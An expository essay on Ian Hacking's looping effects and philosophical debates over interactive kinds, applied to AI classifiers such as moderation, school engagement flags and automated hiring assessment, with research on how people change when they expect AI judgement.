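# Looping effects when AI systems apply and enforce social classifications

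## How a classification can change the people it describes

A social classification sorts people, or the things they do, into kinds such as refugee, genius, abuser, or person at risk of suicide. Doctors, courts, schools and welfare offices have long done this sorting. AI systems now do a good deal of it too, for example when they mark a post as harassment or score a family's risk of child abuse. People may change when they learn how an institution has sorted them or feel the consequences. A writer whose posts keep disappearing may choose different words, and someone who reads a description of an abusive relationship may start to see their own marriage as one. After such changes, the category may no longer accurately describe the people it was applied to.

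The best-known account of the problem comes from the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking (1936–2023), who from 1983 onward wrote a long series of studies of particular classifications, including multiple personality, autism, obesity and child abuse. His cases come from medicine, psychiatry and social administration rather than computing. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Hacking remarked that people might one day become aware of how machines classify them, but he thought the matter could wait until that happened.

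### Making up people and the looping effect

In *Kinds of People* (2007), a lecture to the British Academy, Hacking explained two slogans that run through his work. "Making up people" means that a new classification opens a new way of being a person, one that people can recognise in themselves and live out. The "looping effect" is a two-way process in which a classification changes the people classified, and those changes then force a revision of the classification. Hacking argues that research also affects the people under study, which makes them "moving targets", so earlier findings about them may no longer hold. Yet researchers tend to think of the obese or the suicidal as a definite class with definite properties, and they expect that knowing the properties better will make it easier to help or control the people.

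Put together from the book and the lecture, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Experts define a kind of person and attach beliefs to it about what such people are like and how they came to be so.
2. The people in question hear about this, or live under institutions that treat them accordingly.
3. They change. Some grow into the description and others try to get away from it.
4. Some of what the experts believed about the kind stops being true, and they revise the classification or the beliefs that go with it.

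The revised classification then affects people in turn. For the third step, Tsou (2007) quotes Hacking's 1995 explanation that people tend to behave as others expect them to, especially when those others are authority figures such as doctors. The fourth step occurs because people also develop in ways that no doctor expected. If everyone conformed, the original description would become more accurate over time and would not need revision.

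A classification can also change people for the better. Carvings at Persepolis show the subject peoples of the Persian empire bringing the king their typical goods. According to a guidebook that Hacking quotes, the craftsmen tried each year to bring finer work than the year before. If so, they were improving what was true of their own people, and the stereotype had to change too.

Looping requires what Hacking calls an interactive kind, a category whose members can change because of how they are classified. His example is the woman refugee. A woman may learn that she counts as a refugee, a status with legal and practical consequences, and act accordingly. He calls categories such as quarks indifferent kinds, because quarks can't learn what physicists call them. Indifferent kinds can still affect people and be affected by them. Plutonium kills people, and people made nearly all of it, but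 its name makes no difference to the metal. A classification can also affect what it describes without looping. Whether the law counts a Shetland pony as a horse may greatly affect the pony, but the effect doesn't depend on the pony knowing the law.

This contrast depends largely on awareness, but Hacking did not want it to depend entirely on the individual's awareness. Women who speak no English may still, as a group, take on the characteristics of women refugees because boards, schools and social workers treat them as such. By the time of the lecture, Hacking had given up the idea that interactive kinds form a well-defined class, though he still thought the interactions were real. "Interactive kind" remains a convenient description of how some categories behave.

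### Multiple personality: one turn of the loop

Multiple personality was Hacking's first worked example. A patient with this diagnosis seemed to have two or more separate personalities, known as alters. Doctors had described something similar in the nineteenth century, but the idea then largely disappeared. Around 1970, one could still list by name every case in the history of Western medicine, according to Princeton University Press's summary of *Rewriting the Soul*, Hacking's 1995 book on the subject.

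Around that time, a few striking cases appeared and a few psychiatrists began diagnosing multiple personality again. The New York Review of Books dates the modern disorder to the 1973 publication of *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's book about one patient. Hacking regarded it as the first book to tie multiple personality firmly to child abuse. It gave the classification a picture of the typical patient and a theory of the disorder's cause.

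More and more unhappy people then turned up with the symptoms. In Hacking's account, they at first had the two or three personalities their doctors expected, but within a decade the average was seventeen. An extract from *Creating Hysteria*, a book on the same episode (posted by the bookseller eCampus), gives a similar average from a study of 236 cases: sixteen, the same number Sybil had. It also cites one expert's estimate of almost 40,000 new cases between 1985 and 1995. The number of diagnoses is weak evidence that anybody changed, because doctors who are looking for a disorder will find more of it. The growth in personalities per patient is better evidence because it concerns what patients did and said, although therapists were by then drawing personalities out as part of the treatment.

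The new symptoms fed back into the diagnosis. Therapists came to see having many alters as standard and looked for them in the next patient. Psychiatrists also decided that the cause was early sexual abuse whose memory the patient had repressed, and patients, as Hacking drily puts it, "obligingly retrieved the memories". According to the eCampus extract, none of the older cases collected by Taylor and Martin included a report of early sexual trauma, whereas most of the new patients reported abuse in childhood. The comparison shows that the typical patient of the 1980s was very different from the one in the older literature, but it cannot separate memories that therapy produced from abuse that earlier doctors never asked about.

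This completed one loop: patients came to fit the doctors' description, then changed until it no longer fit them, and doctors rewrote it for the next patients. The change also reached beyond the clinic. In 1991 Hacking visited a "split bar" for multiples, a counterpart to gay bars that he had been confident in 1983 could never exist.

In 1994, the American Psychiatric Association renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder in its diagnostic manual. Hacking thought more than the name had changed, because doctors no longer expected patients to have several fully distinct personalities, and patients no longer came to them with such personalities. But The Skeptic's Dictionary, an online reference work, maintains that the list of symptoms stayed essentially the same. Both could be right if the manual kept its wording while patients changed. In that case, the renaming would be poor evidence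 of a second turn of the loop, though the first turn does not depend on it.

Hacking thought it was a waste of time to argue over whether multiple personality really existed. He separated two claims that people tend to confuse. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. Believers in the diagnosis reject this because they think the earlier patients went undiagnosed, and sceptics reject it because they think there never were any. The second is that in 1955 nobody experienced themselves, or dealt with family, friends and employers, as a multiple, and that in 1985 people did. Both camps can accept the second claim, and it is the one Hacking needed for his argument about "making up people".

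In *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006), a shorter version of his lecture, Ian Hacking thought it absurd to say that there were no high-functioning autistic people in 1950, since there probably were some, under other descriptions. But he argued that being a high-functioning autistic person was not then a way to live and to understand oneself, and that by 2000 it was. A category can therefore make up people in this sense even when it describes a real condition, so showing that a classification has changed people does not show that someone invented the condition.

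### The five parts of the framework

Hacking set out five elements that act on one another when a classification changes people. He wanted to correct a tendency among philosophers, himself included, to write as if the name alone caused the change. The examples are from multiple personality.

- Classification: the category with its name and criteria, here a disorder in the psychiatric manuals.
- People: those who fall under the category, in this case unhappy people who were unable to cope.
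- Institutions: the organisations that put the category to use, from clinics and a professional society to training weekends and television talk shows.
- Knowledge: whatever passes for fact about the kind, such as that abuse causes the disorder or that five per cent of the population has it.
- Experts: the professionals who produce this knowledge, judge it and apply it in their practice.

The "knowledge" does not have to be true or come only from experts. Beliefs that everyone later regards as dreadful mistakes affect people just as much as sound ones do, and the theory of abuse reached patients through talk shows as well as through doctors. Experts may also disagree. Hacking recalls a doctor in Ontario whose patient announced that she had multiple personality. The doctor asked to see her health insurance card, which had one name and one photograph, and told her that this was the person he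 was treating. Hacking thought that if the doctor had won her over, she would probably have become a very different kind of person from the one she would have become under a doctor who believed in the diagnosis.

Institutions can also change a category simply by administering it. School systems in prosperous countries pick out children with developmental problems and send them to special services. Hacking pointed out in the London Review of Books that the criteria for selecting these children come to define what it is to be autistic. In California, every public school had to place some special-education children in each ordinary classroom. Hacking observed that the children knew how the schools classified them and were developing new patterns of behaviour, as individuals and as a group. He predicted that the schools would have to change the classification as a result.

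AI systems that classify people produce plenty of numbers, but the numbers are hard to interpret. When a category covers more people than it used to, the classification may have changed the people, or only the definition or the way cases are found may have changed. An early survey in the Camberwell district of London found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, and a report on national surveys in the United States in 2006 gave 57. Part of the rise reflects wider definitions and more watchful schools and doctors, and Hacking treated it as an open question whether autism itself had become more common.

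### From a written definition to an automated action

AI systems are used at this administrative end. A classifier, broadly, is any AI system that assigns a case to a category, whether it is a small scoring model built for one task or a large language model following a written policy. Suppose a social media company wants to remove harassment.

Someone at the company first writes a definition of harassment, with exceptions for satire and for quarrels between friends. There are two common ways to build a system that applies it. Annotators can label thousands of posts as harassment or not, and engineers then train a model to reproduce the labels. Or the company can put the definition into a prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives together with the post. Many systems output a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for posts that look more like harassment. A language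 model may also return just a yes or no.

The company sets a threshold that determines which scores lead to action. If the threshold is 0.8, the system removes a post that scores 0.83 and leaves up one that scores 0.79. A lower threshold catches more harassment but also removes more innocent posts, so the choice depends on which mistakes the company minds more. The company's reasons may have little to do with harassment. Lu and Kay (2022) argue that algorithms deal with people's identities for a financial purpose, whether that is to fix people as subjects, mine their data or hold their attention. When a post scores above the threshold, the system removes it, suspends the account or refers the case to a human reviewer. In other settings, the referral might go to a crisis line or a social worker. The person concerned usually sees only the action taken.

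A trained model sorts cases under a word such as "harassment" by an internal pattern, which can be called the learned concept and which comes between the definition and the score. This pattern is unwritten and consists of regularities the model picked up in training, which may include some that the definition never mentions, such as a particular spelling of an insult. Putting the definition in a prompt does not remove the learned concept, because a language model interprets the definition using word meanings it learned from its training data.

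The target of a classification is what it is meant to pick out in the world. For a harassment classifier, the target is actual harassment, including kinds that no annotator has seen. Engineers can't feed the target itself into a computer, so they use a proxy, a measurable sign or outcome that stands in for it. The annotators' labels are one proxy, and user complaints are another. A model trained on complaints learns what draws complaints, which includes some harassment but also unpopular opinions.

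It is easy to confuse a concept with its target. Hacking noticed that he had done this with child abuse, which he had once called both a real evil and a construction, when the evil was the behaviour and the construction was the idea of it. With AI systems, this confusion hides a practical problem, because the concept and its target can change separately. The psychiatrists in Hacking's story kept meeting patients and adjusting their picture of them. The concept in a trained model stays the same until somebody retrains or replaces the model, however much the people it classifies have changed.

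Such changes do not always worsen the fit between a model's learned concept and its target. If the threat of removal persuades people to stop harassing one another, their conduct has changed a great deal, but the model may sort the remaining posts as well as before. If they continue the harassment in coded language, the model will miss it. And if users come to see as harassment what they once tolerated as rudeness, the target itself may have shifted. Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether using AI systems to apply categories such as abuse, harm and consent changes how people act and understand themselves. The second is whether any such changes make the learned concept fit its target less well.

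## What counts as a looping effect and what does not

Writers sometimes use "looping effect" for any case in which a label influences somebody. Looping in that sense is very common, and finding it helps little in predicting whether a category will stop fitting the people placed in it. Hacking doubted that anyone could give a general account and preferred to write the history of one category at a time. His critics have been more willing to define the effect, and their definitions make it possible to check whether a case qualifies.

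### Two phases and three conditions

Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, divides looping into two phases. In the first, people change their behaviour or characteristics in response to a classification that others apply, or might apply, to them. In the second, those in charge of the classification notice that it no longer matches them, decide that the mismatch is serious, and revise the definition or the theory behind it. Laimann advises against saying that a "kind" changes, because this could mean either that the people change or that experts' beliefs about them do.

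In Hacking's account of schizophrenia, as Laimann retells it, both phases occur twice. When doctors introduced the diagnosis, they emphasised flat affect, a lack of emotional expression. They regarded hearing voices as a minor symptom that also occurred in other conditions, so patients had little reason to hide it and many reported it. About thirty years later, psychiatrists drew up explicit criteria, found that all their patients heard voices, and made this a major sign of the disorder. People then tried to avoid the diagnosis and stopped reporting voices, and psychiatrists gave the symptom less weight. The evidence is about what patients told their doctors, so it doesn't show whether they heard voices more or less often. But doctors diagnosed from these reports, so a change in reporting was enough to disrupt the classification.

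When people change because of how others classify them, that is only the first phase of a looping effect. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, calls this phase classificatory feedback, whether or not anyone later revises the category. Tsou thinks it happens with most classifications in the human sciences. A diagnosis of depression will change how a patient feels and behaves, but it need not change what "clinical depression" means or the signs by which doctors recognise it, such as persistent sadness. Tsou argues that Hacking inferred looping, which is much rarer, from feedback, and so concluded too quickly that kinds of people are moving targets. This criticism assumes that Hacking meant all kinds of people. Tsou concedes that one could read Hacking as saying only that some kinds loop, which Tsou also believes.

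Tsou sets demanding conditions for a real loop. Together with Laimann's phases, they give a test in three parts:

1. People change because of the classification.
2. They change in a similar way and in large numbers.
3. Their changes make it necessary to revise the content of the category.

The first condition is that the classification caused people to change. People change for many reasons, so one has to ask whether they would have changed anyway. The best evidence would be a comparison with similar people who were never classified that way, but historical cases seldom offer one.

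Tsou's second condition is that the change must be uniform across a significant number of people, but Tsou gives no figure. If half of them conform to a description and half rebel against it, the description may remain about as accurate as before. If one sizeable group changes in the same direction, experts may create a subtype for it and leave the rest of the category unchanged.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. For Tsou, the content of a category includes the stereotype of a typical member as well as the criteria for membership, so a category can loop while its official definition stays the same. A change in who belongs to the category is not enough. Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, describes people who reject the label "child abuser" and change their behaviour until the label no longer applies to them. The category then has fewer members, but nobody has had to change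 their beliefs about child abusers. Khalidi treats this as a relatively minor case of interaction, and by the three-part test it is feedback without looping.

Changes that experts already expect do not force them to revise a classification. Laimann notes that the boiling point of water varies with air pressure, yet chemists consider water stable because they know how its boiling point varies. Similarly, if doctors expect patients to become anxious after a diagnosis, the anxiety gives them no reason to rethink the diagnosis. Laimann calls some human categories "capricious" rather than unstable because the difficulty comes from changes that undermine experts' understanding. Tsou thinks revision is least likely where a category picks out a stable biological condition.

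In Laimann's account, nothing guarantees that those in charge will decide to revise a category that needs it. If they don't, the loop remains incomplete, and the institution keeps using a description that has become false.

### Effects that resemble looping

Looping overlaps with several better-known effects, and an invented example can separate them. Suppose a school district uses software to flag pupils as "disengaged". The district uses this label to mean pupils who have lost interest in schoolwork, and its staff expect such pupils to miss lessons and learn little. The software can't observe interest directly, so it counts how often each pupil logs in to the homework website.

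Ana learns from a teacher that she has been flagged. She begins to see herself as no good at school and stops trying. This is a labelling effect. Sociologists of crime developed labelling theory to explain how a person whom others treat as a criminal may come to behave like one. Laimann notes that the theory covers only the first phase of looping. Ana now fits the district's category better than before, so the district has no reason to revise it because of her.

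A self-fulfilling prophecy can occur even if the pupils never accept the label. The American sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. His best-known example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. In the school, the software might wrongly flag attentive pupils who have no internet connection at home. If their teachers then stop calling on them, the pupils get bored and lose interest, which makes the flag accurate. Computer scientists study a broader class of cases, called performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data later used to judge it.

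Khalidi counts such self-fulfilling categories as interactive, along with "self-defeating" ones, where people make a classification wrong by rejecting it or by behaving in other ways that don't fit it. The difference matters for the three-part test because a prophecy that merely comes true does not change the category's content. It can still start a loop, as it did with multiple personality, where patients first matched the doctors' description and then went well beyond it.

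Gaming a measure also differs from a looping effect. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. If pupils find out that the software counts logins, they can open the homework page and then do something else. Logins go up but no longer indicate interest. The district may then switch to quiz results, which would change its proxy for disengagement but not the category itself.

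This distinction is less clear in practice, because institutions often come to treat a proxy as the definition. If the district's rules define a disengaged pupil as one who logs in fewer than three times a week, replacing the rule also replaces the criterion for membership. Gaming could then meet all three conditions. One would have to find out whether the staff treat logins as evidence of disengagement or as its definition.

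A category can also change for reasons unrelated to how people respond to it. Suppose the education ministry decides, to simplify its statistics, that "disengaged" should include pupils who miss school through illness. The number of disengaged pupils rises at once, although no pupil has changed. The category has changed, but the classified pupils did not cause the change.

Looping would take more than any of this. Suppose the district sends all flagged pupils to weekly support sessions, where they get to know one another. Several hundred of them start skipping lessons and working through the course together online. The staff's picture of a disengaged pupil is now wrong about most flagged pupils, who miss lessons but learn a good deal. The district therefore splits the category into pupils who don't attend and pupils who don't learn. This is looping because the flags led to the sessions, the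 sessions led many pupils to change in the same way, and that change led the district to rewrite its description.

Nearly all of these explanations could fit an increase in flags. To tell them apart, the district would need to know which pupils had lost interest before the software flagged them and whether logins were still correlated with learning. It would also need a record of what staff believed about disengaged pupils at the start.

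### Whether people have to know how others classify them

The three conditions omit people's awareness of the classification, which mattered a great deal to Hacking. He used it to answer an objection from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who argued in 1986 that microbes respond to human labels too. Doctors class a microbe as harmful and try to eradicate it, the microbe mutates, and the doctors have to modify their classification. Hacking's "simple minded reply", as he called it, was that microbes do adapt to people, but not because they are aware of what people are doing to them.

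Khalidi finds this reply inadequate. If Hacking simply defined looping so that it requires awareness, the claim that only human categories loop would be trivially true. Hacking needed to show that awareness plays an essential part in the process, and Khalidi thinks the domestication of dogs is evidence that it does not. Some 15,000 years ago, people began to treat certain wolves as tamer than others and, deliberately or not, bred from the tame ones. The animals became tamer still over many generations without having to know anything about how people classified them. Eventually people needed new categories for them, first the dog and later the separate breeds.

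Hacking had another reply, about the bacteria that cause tuberculosis. He wrote that people poison these bacteria with a vaccine partly because of how they describe them, "but it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". Khalidi answers that words alone did not change the patients Hacking wrote about either, since doctors had to pass on the diagnosis and treat people accordingly. This seems right, and it is just as true of automated scores.

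Khalidi does think that awareness makes looping faster. People who realise what others are doing to them can respond within months or years, whereas breeding takes generations. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, questions this difference because bacteria and viruses mutate quickly. Cooper adds that many things respond to causes that affect nothing else. For example, only bacteria are affected by antibiotics, but nobody concludes from this that bacteria are outside the natural order.

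People can also adapt to a classification without thinking about it. Drabek (2010), in *Interactive Classification and Practice in the Social Sciences*, gives the example of gay bars in Greenwich Village in the 1950s and 1960s. Drabek says these bars grew up as people of similar orientation gathered in one place, and nobody had to formulate new norms first. Deliberate argument came later, when the president of a gay rights organisation challenged the law after police raids. Drabek also finds Hacking's reply about microbes inconsistent, because Hacking had introduced "interactive" as a description of classifications but defended the idea by pointing to a feature of the things classified.

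### Acting under a description

Hacking's deeper reason for linking looping to awareness came from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an action is intentional only "under a description". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with Oedipus, who with a single blow struck a man intentionally and his father unintentionally. Oedipus could have explained why he was striking the man in front of him, but not why he was striking his father, because he did not know the man was his father.

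Hacking inferred that new descriptions make new intentional actions possible, and with them new kinds of person. Someone who had picked up the vocabulary of multiple personality could switch to a hostile "persecutor alter", while someone who had never come across it might have mood swings. Khalidi, who quotes this example, points out that patients could learn to switch without knowing the diagnosis or the theory behind it. They still needed some idea of what switching was.

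Cooper thinks Hacking misread Anscombe. Anscombe used "under a description" to mean roughly what philosophers mean by the Latin *qua*, or "as". Oedipus, for example, meant to strike his victim as a stranger and not as his father. Someone can have such an intention without anyone having words for it. Cooper imagines a caveman called Ug, living before language, who bangs two flints together. He may want to light a fire or make a noise, and an observer could find out which by bringing him wood and seeing whether he smiles. If Hacking were right, Ug could not intentionally do either until somebody invented a description of it.

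Cooper accepts that a few actions, such as marrying and promising, are impossible without the descriptions that go with them, but sees no such link for categories like "obese person" or "autistic person". New descriptions may still cause people to do new things, much as a tradition of limericks leads people to write limericks when hardly anyone would otherwise think of it. If this is correct, the arrival of a new category does not prove that anyone has started to act differently. Researchers have to show that it caused a change, as they would with any other cause.

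Hacking called Cooper's paper "astute" but thought it had not identified the underlying problem. By then he had given up the contrast between natural and human kinds that Cooper attacked, but this does not answer the point about Anscombe.

The blog post *Hacking on looping or interactive kinds* (2020) objects that Anscombe's account helps explain what it would be to act as if one had multiple personality, but not why more people began to do so. The spread of symptoms looks more like a placebo effect, which works without anyone intending it, than like people following new rules. The objection is fair, because a loop requires many people to change, and people may not take up a new possibility for action.

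Allen (2021) tries to save part of Hacking's view in *Kinds behaving badly*. Allen agrees that Ug needs no language, but argues that intentional action still depends on classification. To aim at making music rather than fire, Ug must be able to tell the two apart and recognise that something has gone wrong if he sets light to his bearskin. This rescues less of Hacking's argument than it seems to, because Ug draws the distinction himself. Similarly, a woman can decide to leave a husband who controls all her money before any expert has defined financial abuse.

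Allen's better argument is that people can be mistaken about themselves or pretend. For example, someone diagnosed with autism may have heard that autistic people can't bear changes to their routine. She wrongly assumes that this is true of her and keeps strictly to her routine to avoid distress that she would never have felt. She won't behave quite like someone who really is distressed by change, or like someone who knows that she isn't. If enough people make the same mistake, experts may add the resulting behaviour to their description of autism. A pedigree dog, by contrast, can't act on its owner's mistaken belief that it has some trait of its breed.

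Pretence can have similar results. Allen reports that many autistic girls hide their traits at school, and that the American diagnostic manual now allows for masked symptoms. Experts also stopped regarding autism as a condition that mainly affects men and boys, and some women and girls had their earlier diagnoses changed to autism. The content of the category clearly changed, but it is less clear that the classification caused the masking. Women and girls who did not yet have the diagnosis were presumably not reacting to it, and may have been trying to fit in with their classmates. The case therefore supports Allen's claim that pretence can force a revision, but it is a doubtful example of a complete loop.

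### People who do not know their score

Now suppose the school district tells only its staff about the flags. Ana doesn't know she has one, but her teachers do, and they call on her less often.

If looping requires awareness, as Hacking's reply about microbes suggests, Ana can't contribute to a loop. She responds to what her teachers do, but not to being classified as disengaged. But as with the refugees who speak no English, Hacking allowed a loop to run through other people, such as the family. In Ana's case it could run through her teachers, since they know about the flag and treat her accordingly.

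Khalidi does not require Ana to know about the flag. The flag has to lead to treatment that changes her, and the response of pupils like her has to be significant enough for the staff to revise their beliefs. Somebody must know about the classification, but only because somebody has to devise and use it. This position fits the three-part test best, since the test requires the classification to cause the change but does not specify how. Dogs and microbes may also count as looping under this position, but that isn't a problem when the question is about people.

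Cooper's argument has much the same consequence. Ana cannot try to get rid of a flag she does not know about, but she can still deliberately avoid a teacher who ignores her, and she does not need the word "disengaged" to do so. Cooper would see no fundamental difference between this and a change Ana made because she knew about the flag.

On Allen's view, keeping a flag secret from Ana prevents her from reacting to it, but it doesn't prevent her teachers from misjudging her. She can't fake an interest in her work to escape the flag, or conclude from it that she must be bored. But if she is quiet because she is shy, her teachers may mistake her silence for disengagement, and if they do this with enough pupils, silence may become part of their picture of the disengaged pupil.

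People often only partly know how they have been classified. Ana may notice that her exercises are easier than her friends' and conclude that the school thinks she is stupid. She would then be acting under a description, though not the software's label, "disengaged". She might give up on the harder work or put in extra hours to prove the school wrong, and staff who assume she is responding to the software's label would misunderstand either reaction.

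## What is different when an AI system does the classifying

A head teacher with a private list of disengaged pupils could have changed Ana in the same way without software, and census offices and psychiatrists classified large numbers of people long before they had computers. If AI systems make looping more or less likely, it is because they differ in some way from lists, forms and manuals. Hacking's five elements are a convenient way to organize the search for those differences.

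### Hacking's five elements with a classifier in the middle

A committee publishes the criteria for a psychiatric disorder, and patients can read them to learn what the diagnosis means. When an AI system does the classifying, it is harder to say who writes the classification, because the concept the system has learned can differ from the written definition. Neither the policy staff nor the engineers could write out the category exactly as the system applies it, so someone who wants to avoid the label has to work out what it covers from the system's decisions.

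The role of the experts changes more. Hacking's doctor in Ontario could refuse to believe in multiple personality while a colleague nearby believed in it. A single model used everywhere leaves no room for such disagreement, and its low cost gives institutions a strong reason to use it. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) describes an experiment on how people work for an AI judge, which required grades for about 4,160 short image captions. Three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each on the grading and cost $6,480 in total. ChatGPT cost $11.67, and writing and running the script took one day.

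A model's faults are also the same for everyone it classifies. When Almog and colleagues first asked ChatGPT to grade a caption on three criteria at once, it sometimes gave the same score and justification for all three, so they had to ask about each one separately. A careless human grader affects only the work they read. This difference matters for Tsou's condition that many people must change in a similar way, because people who face the same classifier are reacting to the same thing, while patients whose doctors disagree may change in different ways. The uniformity is limited because companies choose different models and thresholds, and a language model can give different answers to the same question.

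When an AI system does the classifying, an institution can act on a classification that nobody there believes. Boards and social workers knew that the women in Hacking's example were refugees and treated them accordingly. But if the homework software gives easier exercises to every pupil it flags as disengaged, Ana's school is treating her that way even though no teacher has formed an opinion of her or even knows about the flag. This makes it easier for the classification to change her. It also makes a complete loop less likely, because in Laimann's second phase the people in charge have to notice that the category no longer fits, and nobody at the school is checking whether it does.

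A patient usually hears a diagnosis from a doctor, but someone ranked low by an algorithm may never find out. Some laws are reducing this secrecy by requiring organisations to be open about assessing people with AI. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, cite the European Union's AI Act, an Illinois law on video interviews and a New York City law on hiring.

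Knowledge, Hacking's remaining element, now includes beliefs about the machine as well as the kind of person. Just as patients had ideas about what multiples were like, job applicants have ideas about what algorithms look for, and these may be quite wrong. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), a review of AI systems in the workplace, stresses that the effect of an algorithm's inferences on people depends heavily on their informal theories about it. The classifier can also produce the supposed facts about a kind, if its decisions go into the records that engineers use to train the next model.

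### Two routes from a classification to a person

A classification can change people because they know or suspect that it exists and adjust to it (the awareness route). It can also change them by altering how others treat them, whether or not they know why (the institutional route). For example, a hidden risk score could affect a family if a social worker sees it and the parents don't.

People who aren't told that an AI is classifying them may still guess that it is and change their behaviour. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had played assessment games made by Equalture, a recruitment software company, without being told who or what would judge them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), their average guess was 4.69. Those who suspected an algorithm more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more, though the correlation was weak (0.12).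 But according to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where one of the researchers works, the company's software did not use AI, which would mean that some applicants adjusted their behaviour because they wrongly suspected it did.

A classification tends to change people differently depending on whether they know how it is made. A pupil who knows that the school counts her logins can game the count. If she doesn't know, the flag may still change her, for example because the easier exercises it leads to bore her, but then it is more likely to change her interest, which is what the school wanted to measure. Hiding a score therefore protects the proxy from gaming, but the classification can still change what the proxy was meant to measure.

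Experiments mostly test the awareness route because researchers can easily tell half of their participants that an AI will judge them. Testing the institutional route would mean secretly scoring people and treating them differently for months. Researchers also can't just ask people what has affected them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced their answers more than a biased one had, although both had shifted their answers equally. Those algorithms didn't classify the participants, but the result is a reason to be cautious about people's own explanations of why they changed.

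### Loops between people and learning machines

*Loops, ladders and links* (Fourcade and Johns, 2020) argues that people and machine learning systems now learn continuously from each other. Both need a steady supply of examples. People learn how to behave by trying things out and watching how others react, and a model learns from records of what people have done. Social media companies design their products to draw out more of these records, such as clicks, likes and comments. Users learn in turn from what the system shows them. They also get used to examining data about their past behaviour to decide what to do next, and what they do next becomes new data for the model.

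The "ladders" and "links" of the title are the rankings and the associations between people that this process produces. Once a system connects a group with some behaviour, people can also take the connection into account when they plan. Fourcade and Johns mention the known association between men and video games, which men, women and institutions can all use, resist or work around.

Fourcade and Johns think that people who use these systems come to understand themselves through the data, and so acquire what they call a machine-learnable self. They expect readers to object that this is only a new version of the surveillance that the French philosopher Michel Foucault described, in which people who know they may be watched learn to discipline themselves. They accept that the experience may be familiar to the poor, migrants and others whom institutions have always watched closely, but they think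 users of these systems do more than conform. They support this with examples from social media and with social theory, but they didn't measure anybody's self-understanding, so the claim is best treated as a hypothesis.

A language model can also alter common usage when people read its wording, repeat it and write it into documents, even if nobody ever retrains a model. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) distinguishes this social process from the technical problem of retraining models on their own outputs. It cites estimates that writers used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that by late that year roughly 14% of the text of United Nations press releases was machine-assisted. The same process could affect a social category. If many people ask chatbots whether a partner's conduct is abusive and repeat the answers to friends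 and lawyers, the chatbots' wording could become part of the language from which later models learn the word "abuse". The figures show only that machine-assisted text is common in some formal writing. As Liapis and Panagopoulos point out, such findings do not yet address what words mean.

Beyer's dissertation, *Social Construction in the Age of AI* (2025), applies Hacking's theory to chatbots. It starts from new categories such as the virtual therapist, the AI companion and the AI partner, which users, communities and institutions develop together and which the models' technical abilities also shape. Beyer argues that current language models participate directly in this process and are "both classified and classifier". People classify the model as a companion, and the model helps create the knowledge by which people classify themselves and others. A more cautious view is that the model takes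 part only indirectly, as a search engine might.

Beyer's argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For this argument, a language model's observable behaviour only has to show some grasp of context and values and have social consequences. Beyer doesn't claim that language models are conscious.

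Whether one accepts the "classified" half depends on the old dispute about microbes. A model might well change because of how people classify it, for instance if engineers train it to be a better companion or if it is trained on stories about AI companions. Khalidi's dogs changed in a comparable way, through what breeders did with them. Someone who thinks looping requires real awareness will reject both cases. But the "classifier" half matters more to the people being classified, and it doesn't depend on the intentional stance. Reading in a model's reply that her marriage sounds abusive can change how a woman sees it.

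An obvious objection to all of this is that looping doesn't need AI, and the objection is right about the mechanism. A census applies one set of categories to an entire country, a diagnostic manual can bring the same diagnosis to every clinic, and files that their subjects never saw are nothing new. Hacking developed his whole account from classifications of this sort. Neither Fourcade and Johns nor Beyer describes a way of changing people that has no counterpart in a school, a clinic or a welfare office.

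An AI system that keeps learning from its users can change its learned concept even if nobody has noticed a problem or touched the written definition, whereas a census office or a psychiatric association has to decide to revise its categories. Laimann's second phase can therefore happen without anyone deciding on it, which is a real departure from manuals and supports Fourcade and Johns. But this applies only to systems that engineers keep retraining on data from their users. A classifier that a company trains once and leaves alone is more rigid than a manual, because a doctor can interpret a manual in light of the patient in front of her.

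The other difference, which supports Beyer, is that a chatbot can discuss a category with millions of people and fit its answers to what each of them says. A manual can't discuss a diagnosis with a patient, and doctors differ from one another and have limited time. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025), a philosophical paper on self-tracking and chatbots, suggests that because a chatbot responds to its user, it can stand in for another person in shaping the story the user tells about herself. Language models therefore combine the reach of a manual with some of the influence of a doctor's conversation. It seems plausible that this would speed up looping, but establishing it would require comparing people who got the same label from a model, a doctor and a printed form, and following them long enough to see whether the category had to change.

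### How people behave when they expect an AI to judge them

The twelve studies by Goergen and colleagues, with 13,342 participants, are the largest body of evidence on the first phase of looping under AI assessment. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. The researchers told some that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the others that a person would. On a seven-point scale, those who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). They also thought an AI would give more weight to analytical qualities than a person would, and this belief accounted statistically for part of the difference.

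The effect also appeared in real applications. The researchers advertised two versions of an event planner job on Upwork, a freelancing website, and received 278 usable applications. On a scale from intuitive to analytical, applicants who expected an AI rated themselves 4.41, compared with 4.02 for those who expected a human recruiter. The researchers couldn't guarantee that applicants were randomly assigned to the two versions, so this result is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

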